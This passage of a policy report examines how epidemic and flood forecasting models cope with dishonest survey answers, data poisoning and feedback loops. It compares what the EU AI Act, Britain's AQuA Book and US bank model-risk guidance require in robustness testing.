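This assumes that a mask fully protects its wearer, which overstates how well masks work. Suppose R0 is 2 and 30 people in 100 wear masks, so that R is 1.4 and infections are rising. If 60% of the other 70 falsely claim to wear one, the authority receives 30 + 42 = 72 claims and calculates an R of 0.56. Starting from 100 infections, it expects five or six in the fifth round of transmission, but there will be about 540.

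An authority that knows the lying rate, d, can undo the damage:

true share = (reported share − d) ÷ (1 − d) = (0.72 − 0.60) ÷ 0.40 = 0.30.

But if it assumes that only 40% of non-maskers lie, it estimates a true share of 53% and an R of 0.93, and still believes that the epidemic is shrinking. If it assumes 70%, it estimates an R of 1.87 and may impose stricter rules than it needs.

The authority in the game makes a similar correction with Bayes' rule. Of the 72 people who claim to wear a mask, 30 do, so it gives each claim a 42% chance of being true. It then compares the hospital numbers expected from each type of behaviour with the actual count, and gives less weight to behaviour that fits badly. If poor fit halves the weight of "masking", the chance that a claim is true falls to 15 ÷ (15 + 42), or 26%. The authority also changes its recommendations on masks and vaccines when the error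 in its hospital prediction is too large.

### What the simulations found

Su and colleagues set the deception rate at 5 to 15% for vaccination and 40 to 80% for masking. The vaccination range fits studies that compared people's answers with vaccination records. The masking range draws on a study in Kenya in which 12% of people said they didn't wear a mask, but observers found that nearly 90% didn't.

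The researchers ran 100 simulations of each case, each with 10,000 people over 26 weeks, and assumed that 30% of people never answer the survey. The table shows when R first fell below 1 for two starting levels of protective behaviour.

| Reporting | Vaccination rate 5%, masking 10% | Both 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone honest | Week 17 | Week 5 |
| Some lie | Week 24 | Week 9 |
| All who don't comply lie | Not within 26 weeks | Week 18 |
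| No reports or recommendations | Not within 26 weeks | Not within 26 weeks |

According to the paper's abstract, well-designed strategies can keep an epidemic under control even when dishonesty is pervasive. The results support this only for the better starting conditions, and even then the epidemic comes under control 13 weeks later than with honest reports. If an infection spreads quickly, most of the harm could occur in those weeks.

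Changing the rewards for lying had a fairly small effect. Raising the share of people who didn't answer had a larger effect, delaying control of the epidemic by about seven weeks when those who did answer were honest, and by about three weeks when everyone with something to hide lied.

The exact timings may be unreliable. The published parameters give an R0 of about 2.9, and the vaccine prevents 45% of infections. Under the paper's formula, R would settle near 2.9 × 0.55 = 1.6 at the vaccination rates in the table, regardless of mask use, because almost everyone would eventually be vaccinated and masks protect only the unvaccinated. The simulated values fall below 1, however, so the simulations presumably calculate R differently.

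### Why control survives the lies

When everyone who isn't complying lies, all the survey answers are the same, so the authority learns nothing from them and has to rely on its earlier beliefs and the hospital count. The recovery by week 18 is therefore stronger evidence that the authority can manage without the survey than that it can extract the truth from dishonest answers.

In the simulation, the hospital count is always accurate, and 5% of symptomatic infections always lead to a hospital stay. If a milder variant halved that share, an authority that saw 100 patients and still assumed 5% would infer 2,000 symptomatic infections when there were 4,000. The lies about masks cause an error in the same direction, so the two sources would seem to confirm each other. Su and colleagues varied the hospital share, but they report no test in which the authority used the wrong one. Accurate hospital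 counts can also be missing when a government most needs them. In Britain, the first systematic hospital data arrived only on 13 March 2020 and had significant problems, according to Ferguson.

Controlling the epidemic also depends on people following the recommendations. The model feeds the recommended levels of masking and vaccination directly into the next week's epidemic, so people who lie about following the rules still respond to new ones. With some people lying and the lower starting levels, about 60% of the population was vaccinated and masking by week 10. An authority that issued randomly varying recommendations never gained control, and its peak hospitalisation was over 50% higher. That is a weak comparison, and a more useful one would be an authority that ignored the survey and responded sensibly to hospital numbers.

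How people lie also matters. Su and colleagues looked for evidence that real distortions follow patterns. In two social media datasets, they found that a small share of false COVID-19 posts accounted for most of the spread of such posts. In an experiment with 855 people, a prompt to think about accuracy improved their ability to tell true headlines from false ones by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1. Neither result concerns people who lie about their own behaviour in a health survey.

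A more relevant test used US vaccination and hospital data from 52 jurisdictions over 27 weeks, but the researchers added the false reports themselves. Their model's error in estimating vaccination was about 72% lower than that of the best alternative method when lying depended on risk, 34% lower when it was persistent, and 21% lower when people coordinated their lies. The model did no better than simpler methods when errors were random, and it did worse than methods that took the reports at face value when the bias drifted over time. This experimental evidence supports the model only if people lie in roughly the ways the model assumes.

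### Surveillance that changes with policy

Drifting bias is a serious weakness because policies can cause it. A fine for going without a mask gives people a new reason to lie about wearing one. Policies can also distort case counts even when people report honestly. Suppose there are 10,000 infections and testing finds 20% of them, or 2,000 cases. The government then expands testing, and the next week it finds 30% of 8,000 infections, or 2,400 cases. Reported cases have risen by 20% while infections have fallen by 20%, so an official who judged the policy by the case count would conclude that it had failed.

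Memon, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Toward World Models for Epidemiology*, propose simulations that include this effect. A world model, in machine learning, is a learned simulation of how an environment changes in response to actions. Theirs has one part for the epidemic and another for its measurement:

next true state depends on (current true state, policy)

observed data depend on (current true state, previous policy)

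In the testing example, the second part would predict that more tests find a larger share of infections, so the simulation could attribute the rise in cases to testing. Memon and colleagues acknowledge that the true state is hard to identify. For example, 2,400 cases could come from 8,000 infections with 30% detection or 12,000 with 20%, and the case count alone can't distinguish them.

Their own examples don't yet solve this. In one, they treat hospital numbers as the truth and link them to infections by a fixed ratio, as in the signalling game. In a larger experiment, they trained a language model on COVID-19 data from the 50 US states to predict whether hospitalisations would rise or fall the following week. Other language models then proposed policies for six weeks from September 2022. The best method cut simulated hospitalisations by 48.7%, compared with 37.1% under the states' actual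 policies. The same simulation was used to improve the proposals and to score the result, so the extra reduction may partly reflect its errors. The model also predicted the hospital trend directly, so the experiment didn't test whether separating the epidemic from its measurement helps.

Measurements that don't depend on people's incentives would make the problem easier. Britain ran large surveys that tested people whether or not they had symptoms. Ferguson calls such data particularly valuable because they show what share of infections the ordinary case count misses. People can still decline to take part, but a change in testing rules doesn't alter the survey results as it does reported cases. For masks, an authority could send observers to a sample of streets and shops, as the researchers in Kenya did. After each policy change, it could use the gap between observed and reported mask use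 to estimate d again.

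## What the rules require of public bodies and their suppliers

Most of the tests described so far were voluntary, and as of December 2026 the law requires little. The European Union's AI Act will require suppliers to test some systems from December 2027, but many public forecasts appear to fall outside this requirement. British government guidance requires an independent check of all analysis but does not require a stress test. US bank supervisors, whose guidance on models is among the most detailed, now say they won't criticise a bank for ignoring it.

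To illustrate the differences, suppose a regional authority buys a neural network that predicts river levels a day ahead from rain gauges and earlier river levels. The supplier refits it every month. In the basic version, a duty officer reads the forecast and decides whether to warn residents. In the automatic version, the forecast also controls lock gates that keep the river off a main road.

### Which models are AI systems under EU law

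The AI Act covers machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude software that only follows rules written by people. An epidemic simulation such as CovidSim therefore probably falls outside the Act, even if a government relies on it heavily. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

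The guidelines also exclude physics-based simulations that use machine learning to run faster, such as a weather model in which a learned component approximates clouds or turbulence. The Commission reasons that such components improve computing performance without going beyond "basic data processing", and it treats many years of established use as a sign of this. That reasoning fits an old statistical method better than a new neural network that replaces part of the cloud physics and could change the rain forecast if it approximates poorly. GenCast would not qualify, because it has no physical equations to speed up. NeuralGCM, which combines equations with a learned correction, might or might not qualify.

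The Commission also excludes very simple forecasts, such as using last week's average temperature to predict tomorrow's. The river formula with its single coefficient is probably excluded too, since the Commission lists linear regression among traditional methods. But it counts machine-learning forecasts of energy consumption as AI, and the neural network in the flood forecast almost certainly counts as well. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a legal commentary, objects that the guidelines don't make clear why some kinds of inference count and others don't.

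### Which forecasts are high-risk

The Act imposes no duties on most AI systems, and its robustness rules apply only to those it classes as high-risk. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on draft Commission guidelines, lists three conditions for an infrastructure system to be high-risk: it must be a safety component; it must help to run roads, critical digital infrastructure, or a supply of electricity, heating, gas or water; and the organisation using it must have official status as a "critical entity". The Commission consulted on the draft until 23 June 2026 and still described it as a draft on its website in September.

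In examples on its *Critical Infrastructure* page, the European Commission classes electricity demand forecasts used to optimise a grid as not high-risk, because separate systems handle safety. It classes forecasts of grid imbalances at 15-minute intervals the same way because it sees no direct link between the system and the harm, although it accepts that a faulty forecast could affect grid stability and supply. The attack experiments on demand forecasts give some reason to doubt the Commission's view that there is no direct link. In the simulations by Chen, Tan and colleagues, false temperatures led the operator to cut off customers, though the simulated operator could not start extra plants on the day.

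Two of the water examples are high-risk. One links live water levels to lock management for road traffic, and the other predicts sewage overflows that affect drinking water. The automatic flood forecast closely resembles the first, so it would probably be high-risk if the authority is a critical entity. The basic version probably would not be, because warning residents is not part of running a road or a water supply. The robustness rules would then cover only the automatic version, even though the same false rain reading could cause a flood in both.

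The Act's high-risk list also includes some uses in public services, such as deciding who is eligible for benefits and prioritizing emergency dispatch. These uses concern individual people or calls, so a regional flood or epidemic forecast would rarely qualify. Such a forecast might qualify if the authority used it to decide which emergency calls to answer first.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law came into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The law postponed the duties for stand-alone systems, including those in critical infrastructure, to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. If the authority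 installs the automatic version in January 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design, it could run the system for three and a half years before the robustness rules apply.

### Article 15

Under the main robustness rule, set out on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, a high-risk system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and keep it throughout its life. The supplier must state the system's accuracy in the instructions, but may be able to choose an average error measure that a missed flood barely affects. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through a backup. Where appropriate, the supplier must take measures against data poisoning and inputs designed to make the model err.

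Article 15 covers feedback loops. If a system keeps learning in use, the supplier must eliminate or reduce the risk that the system's biased outputs distort its later inputs. The article does not mention drift by name, but *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats a shift in the input data as a standard robustness problem and feedback loops as one cause of it.

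The river formula from the start shows how this could happen. A 60 mm storm gives a forecast of 3.0 m, so the authority opens a relief channel and the river reaches only 2.4 m. The next refit adds that record to the three old ones:

b = (70 + 60 × 2.4) ÷ (1,400 + 60²) = 214 ÷ 5,000 = 0.0428.

The forecast for the next 60 mm storm is 2.57 m, below the 2.8 m threshold, so nobody opens the channel and the river rises to 3.0 m. The forecast is too low because the model was refitted to data from the earlier storm, when the first forecast led people to open the channel and this lowered the river. To prevent this, the supplier could record when the channel was open and leave those storms out of the refit. A test could replay a series of storms with the channel in use and check that later warnings still go out.

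Article 15 does not specify this or any other test. Article 9 requires suppliers to test high-risk systems before sale, but against metrics and thresholds that the suppliers themselves choose in advance. Suppliers of systems for critical infrastructure also assess their own compliance, with no outside examiner.

Technical standards are supposed to set out the details. In 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them, but they missed the original deadline of April 2025. A supplier that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. Where no such standard exists, the supplier has to work out for itself what it must do to comply.

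Some unofficial guidance is available. *Article 15*, a checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes a yes-or-no item on whether the supplier has completed reports of robustness tests under difficult conditions, but an easy test would satisfy it as well as a hard one. ECMWF's *Practical guidelines on ethical machine learning* covers weather and climate forecasting, and marks each item as specific to AI or as also applying to physics-based models. This makes it a better fit for the problem of false observations, which can cause errors in both kinds of model.

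### Guidance for American banks

US bank supervisors' guidance covers many of the problems found in flood forecasting, including outdated data and models bought from outside, though the supervisors have no authority over flood forecasts. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other regulators on 17 April, replaced the 2011 text known as SR 11-7. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The supervisors can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor control of models.

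If the authority followed this guidance voluntarily, it would:

1. test the forecast on floods from after the training period, compare alternative assumptions and examine the quality of the data;
2. have experts who are independent of the developers, and influential enough to force changes, review the model;
3. compare forecasts with real river levels, through backtests and continued monitoring, and consider recalibrating or rebuilding the model when errors pass the authority's own limits;
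4. validate the supplier's model even if the supplier keeps the code and data secret;
5. look for weaknesses that several models share, such as dependence on the same rain gauge.

SR 11-7 told banks to use sensitivity analysis, where appropriate, to see how small changes in inputs and settings affect a model's output. The new text does not name sensitivity analysis, though comparing alternative assumptions serves some of the same purpose. It does not mention poisoning either, so a bank could follow all of it without considering what would happen if someone had falsified the archived data.

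### The British government's AQuA Book

In Britain, the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025) is non-statutory guidance for government departments and arm's-length bodies such as the Environment Agency. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations that analysts must either follow or explain why they haven't. It requires someone independent of the analyst to check the work, and a department that buys a model remains accountable for that check.

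The recommendations include checking data for outliers and inconsistencies, and testing a machine-learning model on data held back from its development. Analysts should also consider automatic checks for unexpected behaviour and decide when to retrain the model. The book describes data drift as a threat to a model's "health" and suggests regular reviews. It mentions stress testing only as one of several ways to find errors while a program is running. This is narrower than testing the flood forecast against a falsified archive or a catchment that has been paved over.

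The book does not cover deliberate falsification of data. The closest thing is a training exercise at the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, in which staff examine a sabotaged model. This probably makes them better at spotting planted errors, but it does not test the models the department uses.

The book's approach to pass marks is more useful. The analyst and the official who commissions the work should agree at the start on acceptable accuracy and margins of error. For the flood forecast, before seeing any results, they would decide how many missed warnings to tolerate. Agreed procedures can still miss errors, as the Department for Education's checks did with its school funding allocations for 2024–25.

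### Why nobody can certify a model as safe from poisoning

A law could not simply demand proof that a forecasting model is secure. According to NIST's taxonomy, some modern cryptographic methods have mathematical proofs of security under stated conditions, but widely used machine-learning algorithms do not. Some defences offer guarantees against limited attacks, but most are supported only by experiments, whose results a new attack can overturn. In one case, researchers defeated 13 published defences against input manipulation by designing attacks for each.

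NIST therefore recommends that people who propose a defence also try to break it, as TimeGuard's designers did with their disguised version of BackTime. It also warns that studies of defences often cannot be compared because they start from different assumptions and lack reliable shared benchmarks. Removing suspicious training records works best when the attacker has poisoned a large share of them, so it may miss a subtle attack. Stronger defences can make a model less accurate on ordinary data.

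NIST still considers attack tests before deployment worthwhile, because they can close off many routes of attack and make the rest too much work for some attackers. But it advises organisations to consider other measures. The flood authority, for example, could keep a cryptographic record of the gauge archive, which would reveal any later change to the data but not a gauge that was already reading low when the record was made.

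### The tests for the flood forecast

The table shows how each text treats the main tests. The EU column assumes that the automatic version is high-risk and that the Act's duties already apply. For the basic version, every entry in that column would be "none".

| Test | EU AI Act | AQuA Book | US bank guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floods the model has not seen | Testing required, method open | Recommended | Recommended |
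| Comparison with river levels during use | Monitoring required | Recommended | Recommended |
| Drift, such as paving upstream | Implied | Regular review suggested | Recommended |
| Falsified archive or live readings | Measures required where appropriate, no set test | General data checks only | General data checks only |
| Feedback from earlier warnings | Measures required if the model keeps learning, no set test | None | None |
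| Sensitivity to small changes | Not named | Mentioned, not required | Not named since 2026 |
| Who sets the pass mark | Supplier | Buyer and analyst | Bank |

### Should the law name the tests?

The gap is widest for poisoning, which Article 15 identifies as a threat without setting a test or a pass mark. There are good reasons to leave both open. If the law prescribed one test attack, suppliers would prepare for it and attackers would use another. The right pass mark also depends on the decision, since more false alarms are acceptable for a barrier that protects a city than for a footpath closure. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* likewise offers criteria for adjusting robustness and other controls in proportion to the risk.

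But flexibility lets the supplier choose an easy test. In the river example, the supplier could falsify only the 10 mm record, which leaves the warning in place, and truthfully report that the model had withstood data poisoning. The authority would also struggle to compare two suppliers that had used different attacks. A pass mark may also be set too late to help, as with the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which settled on its coverage rule only after its case forecasts had repeatedly failed.

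These objections support fixed reporting rules more than fixed numbers. Before a test is run, the law could require every supplier to publish the condition it will impose, the threat model, the pass mark and the permitted false-alarm rate. This would be a fairly small addition, because Article 9 already requires thresholds to be set in advance.

Public buyers can already set their own requirements. McCann FitzGerald points out that critical entities can demand high-risk compliance in their procurement documents, and any authority could specify tests in the same way. A contract for a flood model, for example, might require it to give warnings for nine out of ten past floods, with no more than one false alarm a year. The supplier would then have to repeat the test with the heaviest storm's record lowered by 0.3 m, with one rain gauge reading 10% low, and with the river rising a fifth higher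 for the same rain.
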